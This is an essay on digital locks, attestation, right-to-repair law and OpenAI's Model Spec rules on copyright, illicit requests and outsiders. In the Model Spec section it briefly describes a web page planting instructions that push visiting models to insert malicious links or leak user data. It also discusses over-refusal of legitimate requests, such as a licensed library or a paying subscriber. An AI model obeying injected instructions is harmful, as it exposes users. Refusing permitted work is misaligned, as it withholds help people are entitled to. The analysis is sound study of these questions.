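In *Owner Override*, the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold (2003) argued that a company could still lock out rival programs by sealing a secret to its own program and asking for the secret instead of a report. He suggested letting services demand true reports but refuse customers only for security reasons. An instant-messaging service could then turn away a dangerous program but not a safe one from a competitor. Bechtold acknowledged that companies would be tempted to present commercial motives as security concerns, and that a regulator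 would have to tell the two apart.

Stanford CIS (2004) published a compromise that deserved more attention than it got. Bank customers could use any program they liked, and the bank would not see the true report of their software when they logged in. If a customer later sued the bank over a loss, the court could have the report decrypted, and a customer who had used an unsupported program would bear the loss. This meets the bank's legitimate need to avoid paying for other people's risky choices, and it lets customers argue their case before anyone penalises them. It works less well for games, because a cheat spoils the match long before a court could examine the report.

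Manufacturers adopted none of these ideas, and Schoen reported that they had shown little interest in the override.

### Phones and the web

Microsoft never released Palladium in full. It kept the disk encryption that became BitLocker, which mostly protects owners from thieves. In 2015 Stallman added a note to his essay saying that the chips in PCs were harmless because they had failed as a basis for DRM. He retracted this in another note in 2022. By then PCs had a newer version of the chip that could support DRM, and phones routinely used attestation.

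Google's Play Integrity service lets an app check whether a phone is running a Google-certified version of Android. Stallman notes that some banking apps will not run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. GrapheneOS has a strong reputation for security, and its users tend to be unusually careful, so refusing them probably does little to prevent fraud. They are in much the same position as the bank customers who had the wrong browser in 2003, except that they can no longer disguise their software. The shooting game *Valorant* has similarly required a TPM from players on Windows 11 since 2021, to help defend against cheats.

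In 2023 four Google engineers proposed a similar check for websites, Web Environment Integrity. A web page would ask the browser for a report on the device and its software. The browser would pass the request to an attester, such as a service run by the maker of the operating system. The attester would return a signed verdict, which the website would use to decide whether to trust the visitor. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots that click on advertisements, create fake accounts or cheat in games. Sites already try to detect them by collecting details about each visitor's device, which is bad for privacy.

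Critics objected that the proposal would let websites choose their visitors' browsers. A site funded by advertising could turn away any unapproved browser, including one with a built-in ad blocker, and a new browser would need attesters' approval before it could attract users. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, opposed the proposal. The engineers had said they did not want to interfere with browser extensions or shut out new browsers. To keep sites from depending on the reports, they considered having browsers randomly withhold them on a small share of visits. A site that refused everyone without a report would then also lose some visitors with approved browsers. This would have preserved some of the uncertainty that Schoen valued, but the engineers hesitated because a site that needs to stop a particular attack can't ignore a random share of its traffic.

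Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower check for web pages that show media inside Android apps. Apple had introduced a related system, Private Access Tokens, in 2022 with much less protest. The tokens let a website confirm that a visitor is using a genuine Apple device without learning which one. Sites mainly use them to let people skip the puzzles that distinguish humans from bots, so a visitor without a token can usually still enter by solving a puzzle. The consequence of failing the check matters at least as much as the check itself. A bank could likewise respond to an unfamiliar phone by asking for a second password or lowering the transfer limit.

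### Servers that report to their users

In a data centre, the machine's owner is a company and the outsider is the person whose data the company processes. Apple uses attestation this way in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts a request so that only servers running approved software can read it. Apple records the hashes of that software in a public log and lets researchers inspect the programs. The Trusted Computing Group now promotes attestation for similar purposes, and in March 2025 it issued a paper on confidential computing that uses running AI models as its example.

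An owner override would ruin this arrangement, because the operator could install a program that copied every question and have the chip report the approved program instead. Wagner (2003), in *example*, another message to the mailing list, thought the override would not hinder a consumer who wants to check a server before entrusting data to it. He wondered why anyone would send sensitive data to administrators they did not trust. But people do this constantly, often because they have no practical alternative. They may also trust the company and still worry about a dishonest employee or a hacker.

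The owner of a machine shouldn't have the final say in every case. It seems better to consider who would suffer from a false report and what happens to someone who can't provide a true one. If a server's operator lies, its users may lose their privacy, and they have no other way to discover the lie. An operator that refuses to report loses some customers. But when a bank demands a report from a phone, a customer who can't provide one may lose access to their account, while the bank has other ways to detect fraud.

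Attestation gives a server's users limited protection. It identifies the software, but someone still has to read that software to find out what it does. England and colleagues also warned that a skilled attacker with physical access could extract a machine's keys, and a cloud operator always has physical access. Attestation therefore protects users better against hackers than against an operator determined to spy on them.

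### Signal and Windows Recall

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and builds a searchable record, so that people can find something they saw weeks ago. Security researchers found that the record was poorly protected. Microsoft delayed the release, encrypted the record and left the feature off unless the user turned it on. Recall became generally available in April 2025.

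A person who turns on Recall also records what other people have written to them, including messages the sender set to disappear. In May 2025 the encrypted messaging app Signal began to prevent this on Windows 11 by marking its window with a DRM flag, the kind that keeps films out of screenshots. Recall then captures only a blank area. Signal said Microsoft had given app developers no better way to keep private messages out of Recall.

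This restricts what people can do with their own computers, partly for the benefit of outsiders. The other people in a chat have usually made no contract with the user and often have no legal right to prevent a screenshot. Their interest is mostly just a wish, but a reasonable one, because they wrote to a person and did not expect Windows to save the message in an archive that a thief or an abusive partner might search.

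Signal lets the user turn the protection off in the settings after reading a warning. Some people need to, since the flag can interfere with screen readers and magnifiers. Others may want a picture of a threatening message as evidence, as the employee in Stallman's example would. The other people in the chat can't tell whether the protection is on, so they have to rely on the user's good faith. Signal could in principle use attestation to deliver messages only to computers that proved the flag was on. That would protect senders better, but it would prevent the employee, or anyone who had received a threat, from keeping the evidence.

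## Device makers' locks and the right to repair

Film studios lock discs to stop buyers from copying the films. Makers of printers, garage doors and tractors have put similar locks on machines whose owners have no interest in copying anything. These locks let the maker decide, long after the sale, which supplies and parts the owner can use and who can do the repairs.

### Cartridges, paired parts and dealers' software

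In the early 2000s, the printer company Lexmark sold two versions of its toner cartridges for laser printers. Customers could pay full price for a cartridge that anyone could refill, or get a discount on one they agreed to use once and return. Lexmark printed this agreement on the box, and using the cartridge counted as accepting it.

Lexmark enforced the agreement with a chip on the cartridge. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how it worked in *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2004). Each time the owner switched on the printer or shut its door, the printer and the chip both calculated a code from data in the chip's memory. If the codes didn't match, the printer showed an error message and stopped, so a cartridge without an approved chip wouldn't work even if its toner was good.

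Parts pairing applies the same idea to components. The maker gives a part a serial number, and the machine's main computer stores the numbers of its original parts. When someone fits a replacement with an unfamiliar number, the computer may ignore the part, switch off some of its functions or keep showing a warning until an authorised person registers the part with the maker's software. This is the farmer's problem with the new sensor. A genuine part can fail the check as easily as a bad copy. In 2021 repairers found that swapping the screens of two new iPhone 13s disabled face recognition on both, and Apple changed this after complaints.

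A maker can also withhold its repair software from owners. Modern tractors report faults as codes, and a mechanic needs software to read and clear them and to set up new electronics. According to a lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, Deere makes the only software that can do every electronic repair on its machines, and for years it supplied the full version only to its dealers.

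### Garage doors, toner and a game

Congress wrote section 1201, the American ban on circumventing digital locks, with films and music in mind, but it covers any copyrighted work, including software. A maker that puts a small program in its product can therefore argue that anyone who gets past the product's lock has gained unauthorised access to the program.

Lexmark tried this against Static Control Components, which sold refilling companies a chip that let used discount cartridges pass the printer's check. In 2003 Lexmark won an order that stopped the sales, but the Sixth Circuit lifted it the next year. Lexmark had based its claims on two programs. One measured the toner and took up at most 55 bytes. The judges thought copyright probably did not protect it, because it was so short and because the printer would not run unless the chip held an exact copy. Copyright did protect the other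 program, which ran the printer, but any owner could read it straight from the printer's memory, so the judges compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front door.

Makers can respond to this reasoning by encrypting the program. Judge Gilbert Merritt saw this and wrote separately that companies should not be able to win such cases by making their programs longer or harder to read.

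Two months earlier another appeals court, the Federal Circuit, had given device owners broader protection. Chamberlain made garage door openers whose remotes sent a different code each time, so that burglars could not record and replay the signal. Skylink sold a universal remote that opened the same doors, and Chamberlain sued. The judges held that section 1201 gives copyright owners no new property right, and that a company must show a reasonable relationship between the circumvention and a right that copyright already protects, as Patently-O's *Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Technologies* (2004) explains. Homeowners who open their garages with another company's remote do not infringe any copyright. The next year the same court applied this rule to a repair business that had bypassed a password to read fault messages from data-storage machines, and again found no violation.

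The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected the rule in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). Blizzard runs the online game *World of Warcraft*, and MDY sold Glider, a program that played the game's early levels for customers. Blizzard's terms forbade such programs, and its Warden software scanned players' computers for them, so MDY altered Glider to escape the scan. The judges held that Glider's users had broken a contract but not infringed Blizzard's copyright. They still found MDY liable for supplying a tool that got past Warden, because they thought Congress had created a separate right to stop people from getting past access controls, whatever those people do next. They cited a congressional report that likened circumvention to breaking into a locked room to get a book, an act that doesn't infringe copyright if the person only reads the book there.

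The Ninth Circuit probably has the better reading of the statute, because the Librarian of Congress's exemptions are for lawful uses and would have little point if the ban never applied to such uses. But the Ninth Circuit's reading lets a company turn almost any contract term into a federal violation by adding a lock. The Federal Circuit feared that companies would use such locks to monopolise supplies and repairs for their own products. In *MDY* the Ninth Circuit set this worry aside because Blizzard was not trying to shut out a competing game, and left open how it would rule if a company used section 1201 to break competition law.

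The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. A farmer who gets past the lock to use a new sensor probably does nothing illegal under the Federal Circuit's rule, since running the tractor's own software is not infringement, but needs an exemption under the Ninth Circuit's rule. The Ninth Circuit's stricter rule may matter more in practice, because the Federal Circuit mainly hears patent appeals and few section 1201 cases reach it.

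### Exemptions for owners but not for toolmakers

The Librarian of Congress first exempted repairs to cars and tractors in 2015, but delayed the exemption for a year so that safety and environmental regulators could prepare. At first, owners had to do the work themselves, but since 2018 mechanics have been allowed to do it for them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists other exemptions for consumer devices, for food equipment in shops and restaurants, and for medical devices.

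One exemption lets the owners of 3D printers use other companies' printing materials. Michael Weinberg, who directs a law and technology centre at New York University, requested its renewal this year. He notes in *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026) that nobody objected. There is no similar exemption for ordinary ink and toner. An owner whose printer resembles Lexmark's may not need one, but that could depend on whether the maker encrypted the printer's software.

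The serious gap in these exemptions is that they leave the ban on supplying tools in place. The Librarian has no authority to lift it, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021). So a company that sells farmers a program for unlocking their tractors risks a lawsuit, and few farmers can write such a program themselves. In 2017 the news site Motherboard reported that some farmers were buying cracked copies of Deere's dealer software from sellers in Eastern Europe, which is no safer than letting an American company sell a tested product.

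The exemption allows mechanics to act for an owner, but the ban on supply covers services as well as products, and a repair shop that advertises unlocking is offering a service.

Owners face little risk of a lawsuit in practice. In *Unbalanced Interests*, Weinberg (2026) looked for cases under the ban on circumvention itself between October 2021 and October 2024 and found only 12 with a real connection to the ban's purpose. One maker of design software brought five of them, and all 12 also included ordinary copyright claims. His count leaves out suits over supplying circumvention tools, which are the greater worry for a company. During the last exemption round, 96 organisations and individuals wrote more than 1,000 pages to get or oppose permission for uses that were mostly lawful already. One reform Weinberg discusses would tie the ban to infringement, much as the Federal Circuit did.

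On 28 October 2026 the Copyright Office announced it would recommend renewing every exemption except the one for medical devices, which it will reconsider from the beginning. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. Supporters of the medical exemption have until 7 December to submit evidence, and the last replies are due on 22 March 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

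Only weeks earlier, on 1 September, an appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a suit that device makers brought against the medical exemption, as Gayed (2026) recounts in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*. The makers' trade association, AdvaMed, then opposed the exemption's renewal with a new argument. It told the Office that service software and manuals are different works from the software that runs a scanner, with their own locks and licences. If the Office accepts this, a hospital might be free to open the scanner's main program but still be unable to use the tools for fixing the machine. Trimedx, which services hospital equipment, described a repair in which it had to choose between paying the manufacturer's inflated price and leaving the machine broken.

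### The Deere settlement and the repair laws

Competition law and repair statutes avoid the gap over tools because they can require the manufacturer to supply them. The FTC and two states sued Deere in January 2025, and three more states joined later. They alleged that Deere had used its software to monopolise repairs, raising farmers' costs and making them wait longer. Deere settled on 8 July 2026.

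For ten years, Deere must offer farmers and independent mechanics the same repair resources as its dealers. The FTC lists the main ones: reading and clearing fault codes, pairing new electronic parts, restarting a machine after an emissions shutdown, and searching the technical manuals. Deere already sells owners a program called PRO Service and must release the missing functions by 31 December 2026. Ferguson (2026), the FTC's chairman, explains in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that Deere must charge "fair and reasonable" prices that take account of what farmers can afford. Without this condition, Deere could have complied by offering the software at a price nobody would pay.

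The agreement covers a new tool only once more than half of Deere's dealer locations have it. Ferguson's reason is that a tool used by fewer dealers may still be experimental. But a dealer with a new tool could have an advantage for some time before farmers get it. Deere must also pay $1 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026). Repair advocates welcomed the deal, though some wondered why the government had not gone to trial, according to Lipton's *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (2026). A settlement of this kind takes effect when the judge signs it, and in late July the FTC still listed the case as pending.

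Farmers had also sued Deere, which agreed in April to settle for $99 million, according to AgNavigator's *John Deere to pay $99m in right-to-repair settlement, amid ongoing FTC litigation* (2026). Deere admitted no wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether withholding the software was illegal.

Legislators in all 50 states have proposed repair laws, and several states have passed them. Colorado's 2023 law, the first to cover tractors, requires makers to provide farmers with parts, manuals and software. In 2024 Oregon became the first state to restrict parts pairing. A maker there may not use pairing to stop a working replacement part from functioning, to reduce the device's performance, or to show warnings about the part that are misleading and that the owner can't dismiss. Oregon's law covers consumer electronics, so it would not help with a tractor. Colorado and Washington have since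 adopted similar rules on pairing.

Section 1201 is federal law, so states cannot change it. If a phone maker ignores Oregon's rule, a repairer there can't assume that state law permits breaking the lock, and may have to wait for the state to act against the maker.

The European Union's repair directive, which has applied since 31 July 2026, takes a similar approach. Makers of listed products, which include washing machines, refrigerators, phones and tablets but not tractors or printers, must repair them for a reasonable price after the guarantee has ended. They may not use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repairs unless they have a legitimate and objective reason, which can include protecting intellectual property. They also may not stop independent repairers from using second-hand, compatible or 3D-printed parts that meet the relevant laws. The directive's effect will depend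 largely on how broadly courts read the exception for legitimate reasons.

### Whom the locks protect

Makers usually defend their locks on grounds of safety, pollution, theft or computer security. Any of these can be a good reason, because a badly repaired machine can hurt people who had no say in the repair. The locks are harder to defend when they can't distinguish a dangerous repair from a safe one. The tractor's software, for example, checks whether a dealer has approved the new sensor, not whether the sensor works properly.

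The safety argument is most serious for medical devices, since a patient can't inspect the scanner. TechNation, a magazine for hospital technicians, reported that when hospitals and repair companies first sought their exemption, makers warned of harm to patients and weaker cybersecurity, as well as harm to their own market. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the devices, supported the exemption for diagnosis, maintenance and repair but opposed circumventing locks to modify a device (Kerwin, 2024, *FDA issues letter supporting continuation of DMCA exemption for repair*). The FDA has good reason to worry about unsafe scanners and no servicing business to protect, so its support is strong evidence that a general lock on repair is unnecessary. The FDA's distinction between repair and modification also seems right for many other machines.

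The same distinction applies to tractor exhaust. Diesel tractors clean their exhaust with a special fluid, and the software cuts the engine's power if the cleaning system fails. Some owners would like to remove the system, which saves them trouble but pollutes the air for everyone nearby. A lock that prevents this protects bystanders. But a broken sensor can trigger the same loss of power on an engine that is running cleanly, and then the lock only delays the repair. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told a farmers' union that the Clean Air Act forbids disabling the controls but does not prevent independent repair. Deere's agreement to let farmers restart their machines after an emissions shutdown suggests that dealers did not need to control this function.

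Thieves take phones apart for their components, so pairing can protect other phone owners by making stolen parts harder to sell. It can do this without blocking every second-hand part. In 2024 Apple announced that iPhones would accept used genuine parts but restrict parts from phones that their owners had locked or reported lost. Car makers face a similar problem with the codes for making new keys. In the United States, locksmiths can get these codes through a registry that checks their backgrounds and records each request. Both systems still inconvenience some honest people, but they target theft, unlike a rule that only a dealer may do the work.

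Computer security can justify a lock on a car. In 2020 Massachusetts voters passed a law giving owners and independent garages wireless access to their cars' data. Federal safety regulators warned in 2023 that attackers could use open remote access to interfere with steering or brakes, perhaps on many cars at once. Two months later the regulators accepted a compromise that let mechanics near the car connect over a short-range link such as Bluetooth, so they could still do repairs without giving distant attackers a way in.

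The security argument is much weaker for printers. In 2024, Enrique Lores, then HP's chief executive, defended blocking rival cartridges by saying a cartridge could carry a virus. Researchers working with HP had shown that a chip could be used this way, but a cartridge needs a chip mainly because printer makers demand one. During the chip shortage of 2022, Canon sold toner cartridges without chips and told customers how to dismiss the resulting warnings. The printers still worked, although they could no longer measure toner reliably. Lores also gave a franker reason, that HP loses money on a printer if the customer doesn't buy HP's ink.

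Selling a cheap printer and making the profit on ink is legitimate, but it doesn't require a lock. Lexmark gave its customers a discount. It could instead have charged them a deposit and refunded it when they returned the empty cartridge. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that Lexmark could not use its patents to control a cartridge after selling it, even if it was sold for single use only. The company remained free to rely on its contracts. That seems fair, since a customer can dispute a contract claim before paying.

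### What an assistant may supply

Most repair requests don't involve a lock. An assistant can explain a fault code, help to test a sensor or compare the cost of two parts without raising an issue under section 1201. It can also tell the farmer that the exemption exists. If the tractor is a Deere, the assistant can suggest PRO Service and mention that the missing functions are due by the end of December.

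The law becomes uncertain when the farmer asks how to get past the lock. The ban covers anyone who offers or provides a "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" that meets one of its tests. A general explanation of how pairing works is hard to fit into this list, and the constitutional protection of speech is strongest for explanations. Detailed guidance for a particular tractor, given to a paying user, looks more like a service. No American court appears to have decided whether the ban covers an AI assistant's answers.

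Writing a program for the farmer carries more risk. Under the DeCSS rulings, Congress can regulate what code does when it runs. The word "provide" also suggests that the ban can cover a tool that isn't on sale to the public. Much depends on whether a court would examine the assistant or the program it wrote. The assistant has many other uses, so nobody could say that its provider designed it primarily for circumvention. A program whose only function is to get past a tractor's lock would be much easier to find illegal. A developer that advertised an assistant for unlocking tractors would face even more risk, because the ban separately covers marketing a tool for that purpose.

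The provider could argue that the farmer made the program and only used the assistant to do it, much as a programmer uses a compiler (software that turns code into a working program). The exemption would also be nearly worthless if owners could not make the tools they need to use it. These arguments are reasonable when the farmer does most of the work, but weaker when the farmer types one sentence and receives a finished program. If thousands of farmers make the same request, the provider has supplied the tool about as widely as a company that sells it. If an AI agent ran the program on the farmer's laptop, it would also be unclear whether the agent was acting on the owner's behalf, as a mechanic may, or supplying a forbidden service.

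Section 1201 contains a defence for people who make and share tools so that an independently created program can work with other programs. This might cover some repair software, depending on the details. The Federal Circuit's rule would protect a tool that only enabled lawful repairs, but the Ninth Circuit's would not. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's rule applies.

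A provider's own legal risk therefore gives it reason to be careful about code that defeats a lock, even when the owner has every right to use that code. The assistant should tell the farmer that this is the reason. It should not suggest that repairing the tractor is illegal, or that the farmer ought to obey the manufacturer's wish to control repairs. The legal risk is no reason to refuse help with diagnosis or with finding a repairer.

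An assistant should decline a request to remove a car's exhaust system, even if the provider faced no legal risk, because other people would breathe the fumes. A request to program a new car key is harder to judge. The assistant usually can't tell whether the person is the owner or a thief, so it is sensible to refer them to a registered locksmith. It would be silly to be suspicious of a request about a printer cartridge, because the stakes are so low.

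There appears to be no published test of how AI assistants answer repair or unlocking requests. A good test would compare requests that sound alike but affect different people, such as restarting a tractor with a faulty sensor and disabling its exhaust controls. It should also record whether an assistant that refuses explains the law correctly, since a farmer who is wrongly told that the repair is illegal may not look for help elsewhere.

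## OpenAI's Model Spec on creators and other outsiders

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec, so anyone can read what the company wants ChatGPT to do when a request affects an outsider. It released the first version in May 2024. The version of 27 October 2025 contains rules on copyright, illicit behaviour and people outside the conversation, and OpenAI revised the document again a year later.

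### The chain of command

OpenAI calls its ranking of instructions the chain of command. It has five levels of authority, plus a category for text with no authority.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec alone | Respect creators and their rights |
| System | The Model Spec or a message from OpenAI | Write no erotica, except in contexts such as science or art |
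| Developer | Mainly the business that builds the product | Keep to recipes and cooking |
| User | The person making the request, or a default in the Model Spec | Do not insult people |
| Guideline | A weak default in the Model Spec | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Web pages, files, quoted text and the output of tools | A shop's notice telling AI agents to leave |

Nobody can lift a root rule during a conversation, not even OpenAI through a system message. At lower levels, a user can override a user-level default by asking explicitly, and context alone can override a guideline, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to permit swearing. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it expects overly restrictive developers to lose customers to competitors. Competition between developers cannot loosen a root rule, because the rule applies in every product built on an OpenAI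 model.

To decide what to do, the model collects the instructions in the Model Spec and in the ordinary text of the messages. It then drops any that conflict with higher-level instructions or that a later message at the same level has replaced, and follows the rest.

OpenAI keeps web pages out of this process mainly for security. In one of its examples, a web page includes an instruction for visiting language models to put a certain link in their answers. The link might lead to a malicious site, and a more elaborate instruction could trick the model into leaking the user's information. It can be very hard for a model to tell such text from a genuine instruction. Excluding web pages also prevents honest shopkeepers from using theirs to control agents.

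A user can give an outsider's instructions authority, though. A programmer who asks for a new feature normally wants the model to follow the instructions in the project's README file, and OpenAI lets the model assume this. The person buying boots could likewise tell an agent to obey each shop's rules, including any ban on agents, but few buyers are likely to do so.

OpenAI also writes some rules to protect outsiders. The most serious ones concern violence, persecution and mass surveillance. Another protects privacy. A model should give out the office number of Toronto's mayor but not the mayor's personal mobile number, even if that number is online. A separate rule protects copyright owners.

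### The rule on creators

The rule is a single root-level sentence: the assistant "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful to users. The first Model Spec had the same wording, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes. In the first of the rule's two examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a song still under copyright, and the model declines to give them in full but offers to analyse the themes. In the second, a user links to a 2020 news article about COVID and asks to see it. The model answers that it can't bypass paywalls and asks what the user wants to know about that period.

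In the example about the story of the four clever bunnies, the developer has told the model that it is a library assistant and can output any book in full. The model still refuses, because a developer can't override a root rule. OpenAI does not mention whether the library has a licence. A real library might well have one, but nothing in the example suggests that telling the model about it would help. A publisher that built a reading app for its own novels could run into the same refusal.

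A library with a licensed file of a book could probably avoid the limits on reciting it by supplying the text itself, because OpenAI treats text that someone puts into the conversation more leniently than text the model produces from memory. This would also be better for readers, since a model reciting a novel from memory is likely to get parts of it wrong.

OpenAI groups the creators rule with its other rules on restricted content, such as those on weapons and private data. It allows no exceptions to these rules for informational or historical purposes, except that it treats material the user supplies leniently. This strictness suits a recipe for a nerve agent, which is equally dangerous whatever the reader wants it for, better than it suits copyright, where fair use depends heavily on the purpose of the copying. The rule can still be consistent with fair use if a creator's "rights" are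 only those the law grants, since a critic who quotes two lines would then violate none of them. OpenAI's examples support this reading, as they all concern complete works. But they don't show where between two lines and a whole song the model should stop, which leaves much of that decision to training and copyright filters.

In an essay on the first version, Mowshowitz called the lyrics and the paywall "importantly distinct". Refusing to provide lyrics achieves less, because they are easy to find elsewhere, often on a free, licensed website, whereas someone who can't get a paywalled article may subscribe. The case for refusing is therefore stronger for the article, but OpenAI covers both with the same rule at the same level.

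### Shops, tractors and illicit behaviour

The rules on illicit behaviour and on side effects are the most relevant to the boots and the tractor. Neither example under the creators rule involves a platform's terms or a lock on a device.

OpenAI's Model Spec says a model should refuse to give guidance, instructions or improvements to a plan if the user wants help with something illicit. Whether the model should refuse can depend on what the user reveals. A user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb should get the formula, but one who says they want to build the bomb should not, because OpenAI regards helping at that point as an implicit endorsement. If the user's purpose is unclear, the model should normally assume good intentions and help. It should never ask about the purpose in order to decide whether to refuse.

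"Illicit" plainly covers theft and fraud. It is less clear whether it covers breaking a shop's terms, but if it did, the model would also have to refuse to help a tenant move out before the end of a lease, which would be absurd. It seems more sensible to let the agent warn the buyer that the shop may close the account and then order the boots.

The tractor case is harder, because section 1201 can make getting past the lock illegal even when the repair is lawful. The rule may also disadvantage candid users. A farmer who pastes in a fault code and asks what to do will probably get help, while one who asks how to get past the manufacturer's lock may be refused, although both want the same repair. With information about the repair exemption, a model would have less reason to treat them differently.

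The rule on side effects applies when the model acts as an agent. In the 2025 version it is a root rule, under which the model should prefer actions that are easily reversible and "minimally disruptive — to the user, as well as non-users". Suppose the boots are out of stock and the buyer wants to know when they return. The agent could check the shop's page every second, but checking once an hour would serve the buyer nearly as well and put far less load on the shop's server. The agent can show this kind of consideration with almost no disadvantage to the user and without deciding whether the shop's terms are binding.

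### Declining without policing

OpenAI's Model Spec bans models from acting as enforcers, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. The ban is part of a root-level rule against models adopting goals of their own, which also forbids them to pursue revenue for OpenAI or evade shutdown.

The ban applies even when the user may be in danger. In another example, a user is frightened because a stranger is hanging around outside the house at night. The model should advise calling the emergency services, but OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model announces that it is contacting the police itself. If a model shouldn't call the police unasked in that situation, it certainly shouldn't write to a music publisher about a user who wants lyrics.

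The model should also assume that users have the necessary rights and permissions for text they paste in and ask it to translate, summarise or reformat, even if the model could not have produced that text itself. OpenAI's reason is that its terms of use forbid people to use the service in ways that violate others' rights. It adds that the user already has the text and that many other tools could transform it.

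One example applies the presumption to a case where third parties might object. A user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and OpenAI wants the model to make it. Some alumni would probably rather not be in a stranger's spreadsheet, but the model cannot check whether the user is a stranger or the person who organises the reunions.

The presumption covers only text that the user has put into the conversation, so a title or a link is not enough. The model is also not allowed to fill in missing parts, such as the rest of a song when the user has pasted only the first verse.

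These rules fit together reasonably well if they are meant to keep the model from contributing to infringement without making it police the user. The creators rule limits what the model reproduces, and the presumption stops it from demanding proof of ownership. OpenAI also tells the model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. Refusing to print lyrics and not reporting the person who asked are both inaction, so the creators rule and the ban on enforcement will seldom conflict.

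But the ban applies only when the model acts on its own initiative. OpenAI allows a model to consider enforcement when this is strictly a means of following the chain of command, which includes developers. A record company with its own lyrics app could presumably tell the model to flag anyone who pasted in an unreleased song. Users may not see a developer's instructions, so they might never learn that the app was flagging people.

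Besides referring dangerous cases to the police, OpenAI may block particular requests and respond to reports of unauthorised content. It keeps these measures separate from the Model Spec, partly because the model often lacks the context to judge whether someone is misusing the service. This separation is sensible because a publisher can complain to the company, whose staff can look at more than one conversation and hear the user's side. They may not do so, however, and a user can still lose an account without the model being involved.

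### A subscriber asks for an article

In OpenAI's paywall example, the user asks only to see an article, but OpenAI describes this as a request to bypass a paywall. The user may well be a subscriber. Someone who subscribes to a newspaper could send ChatGPT a link to one of its articles and ask to see it in exactly the same words.

The instruction to assume good intentions suggests that the model should believe she has paid. But the model isn't logged in as her, so it could show her the article only by getting round the paywall or reproducing the text from memory. It should decline to do either, though it has no reason to suspect her of anything. The most useful reply would suggest that she open the article and paste in the text. The model can then assume she has paid for it and summarise it, translate it or explain a chart that puzzled her.

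If she uses an AI agent in a browser where she is already logged in, the agent can open the page with her access. It doesn't bypass anything, so the creators rule, as OpenAI illustrates it, gives no reason to refuse. The newspaper's terms may still forbid automated reading, which raises the same issue as the boot shop's ban.

Or she might be a subscriber who has forgotten her password and asks for a way around the paywall. The newspaper would lose nothing if she used one, since she has already paid. But the same method would work for non-subscribers, and the model can't tell who has paid. It can help her reset her password instead, which takes a few minutes. In all of these situations, the model should not tell the newspaper what she asked for.

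In OpenAI's sample reply, "I can't bypass paywalls" may sound to the user like a technical limitation, when the model is following a rule. A better reply would say that the model won't go around a paywall but can work with text she supplies, so that she knows what to do next.

### Whose interest a refusal serves

The Model Spec opens with OpenAI's three goals: to release models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. In a March 2026 article, OpenAI explained that these goals are not direct instructions to the model but should help resolve ambiguity about how the rules apply. A rule of one sentence and a few examples leaves plenty of ambiguity. So by OpenAI's own account, its wish to avoid lawsuits can legitimately influence how far a model goes in refusing requests about copyright.

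A refusal sometimes also serves the creator. If it sends someone to a licensed lyrics site, the songwriter may earn a little from the visit. But when the model refuses a library that has a licence, the author gains nothing and may lose a reader, while OpenAI avoids the risk of trusting a developer who is lying. The newspaper likewise gains nothing when the model refuses to give a subscriber an article she has paid for.

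The distinction between linking and pasting fits OpenAI's interests better than the publisher's. A translation of a whole song can infringe copyright whether the model found the lyrics or the user pasted them in. But a user who pastes them has accepted terms of use that forbid infringement, so more responsibility falls on the user. OpenAI's own reason, that the model adds little to what the user already has, is also good, and both reasons may have played a part.

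It is legitimate for a company to avoid lawsuits. Copyright law is supposed to make infringement expensive, so that a company has a reason to respect songwriters whether or not it cares about them. But OpenAI pays for a lawsuit, while an unnecessary refusal mostly hurts the user, so the company is likely to refuse more than the law requires. Competition should limit this, since annoyed users can switch to another assistant, but not by much if every provider fears the same lawsuits.

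When a local law makes a model leave out something the Model Spec would otherwise allow, OpenAI requires the model to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. The sample refusals on lyrics and paywalls give no reason, and it would help if they did. A songwriter who asked for her own lyrics would at least learn that the refusal came from a general rule and not from a judgement about her.

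### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Most dealings with outsiders are like this, because the user rarely mentions the outsider.

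The rule on creators has probably survived. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found that the red lines on matters such as violence and surveillance were unchanged and that the new document was similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Newsroom America lists no change to the creators rule and none concerning platform terms or locks on devices. It does list a default on following relevant social norms, which the German trade site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also counts among the new principles.

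Social norms could help outsiders whose only claim is a wish. For example, a model that follows those norms would hesitate to help spread a friend's secret. The default helps the boot shop less because there is hardly a norm yet. Retailers disagree about whether to admit AI agents, and most shoppers have never thought about it.

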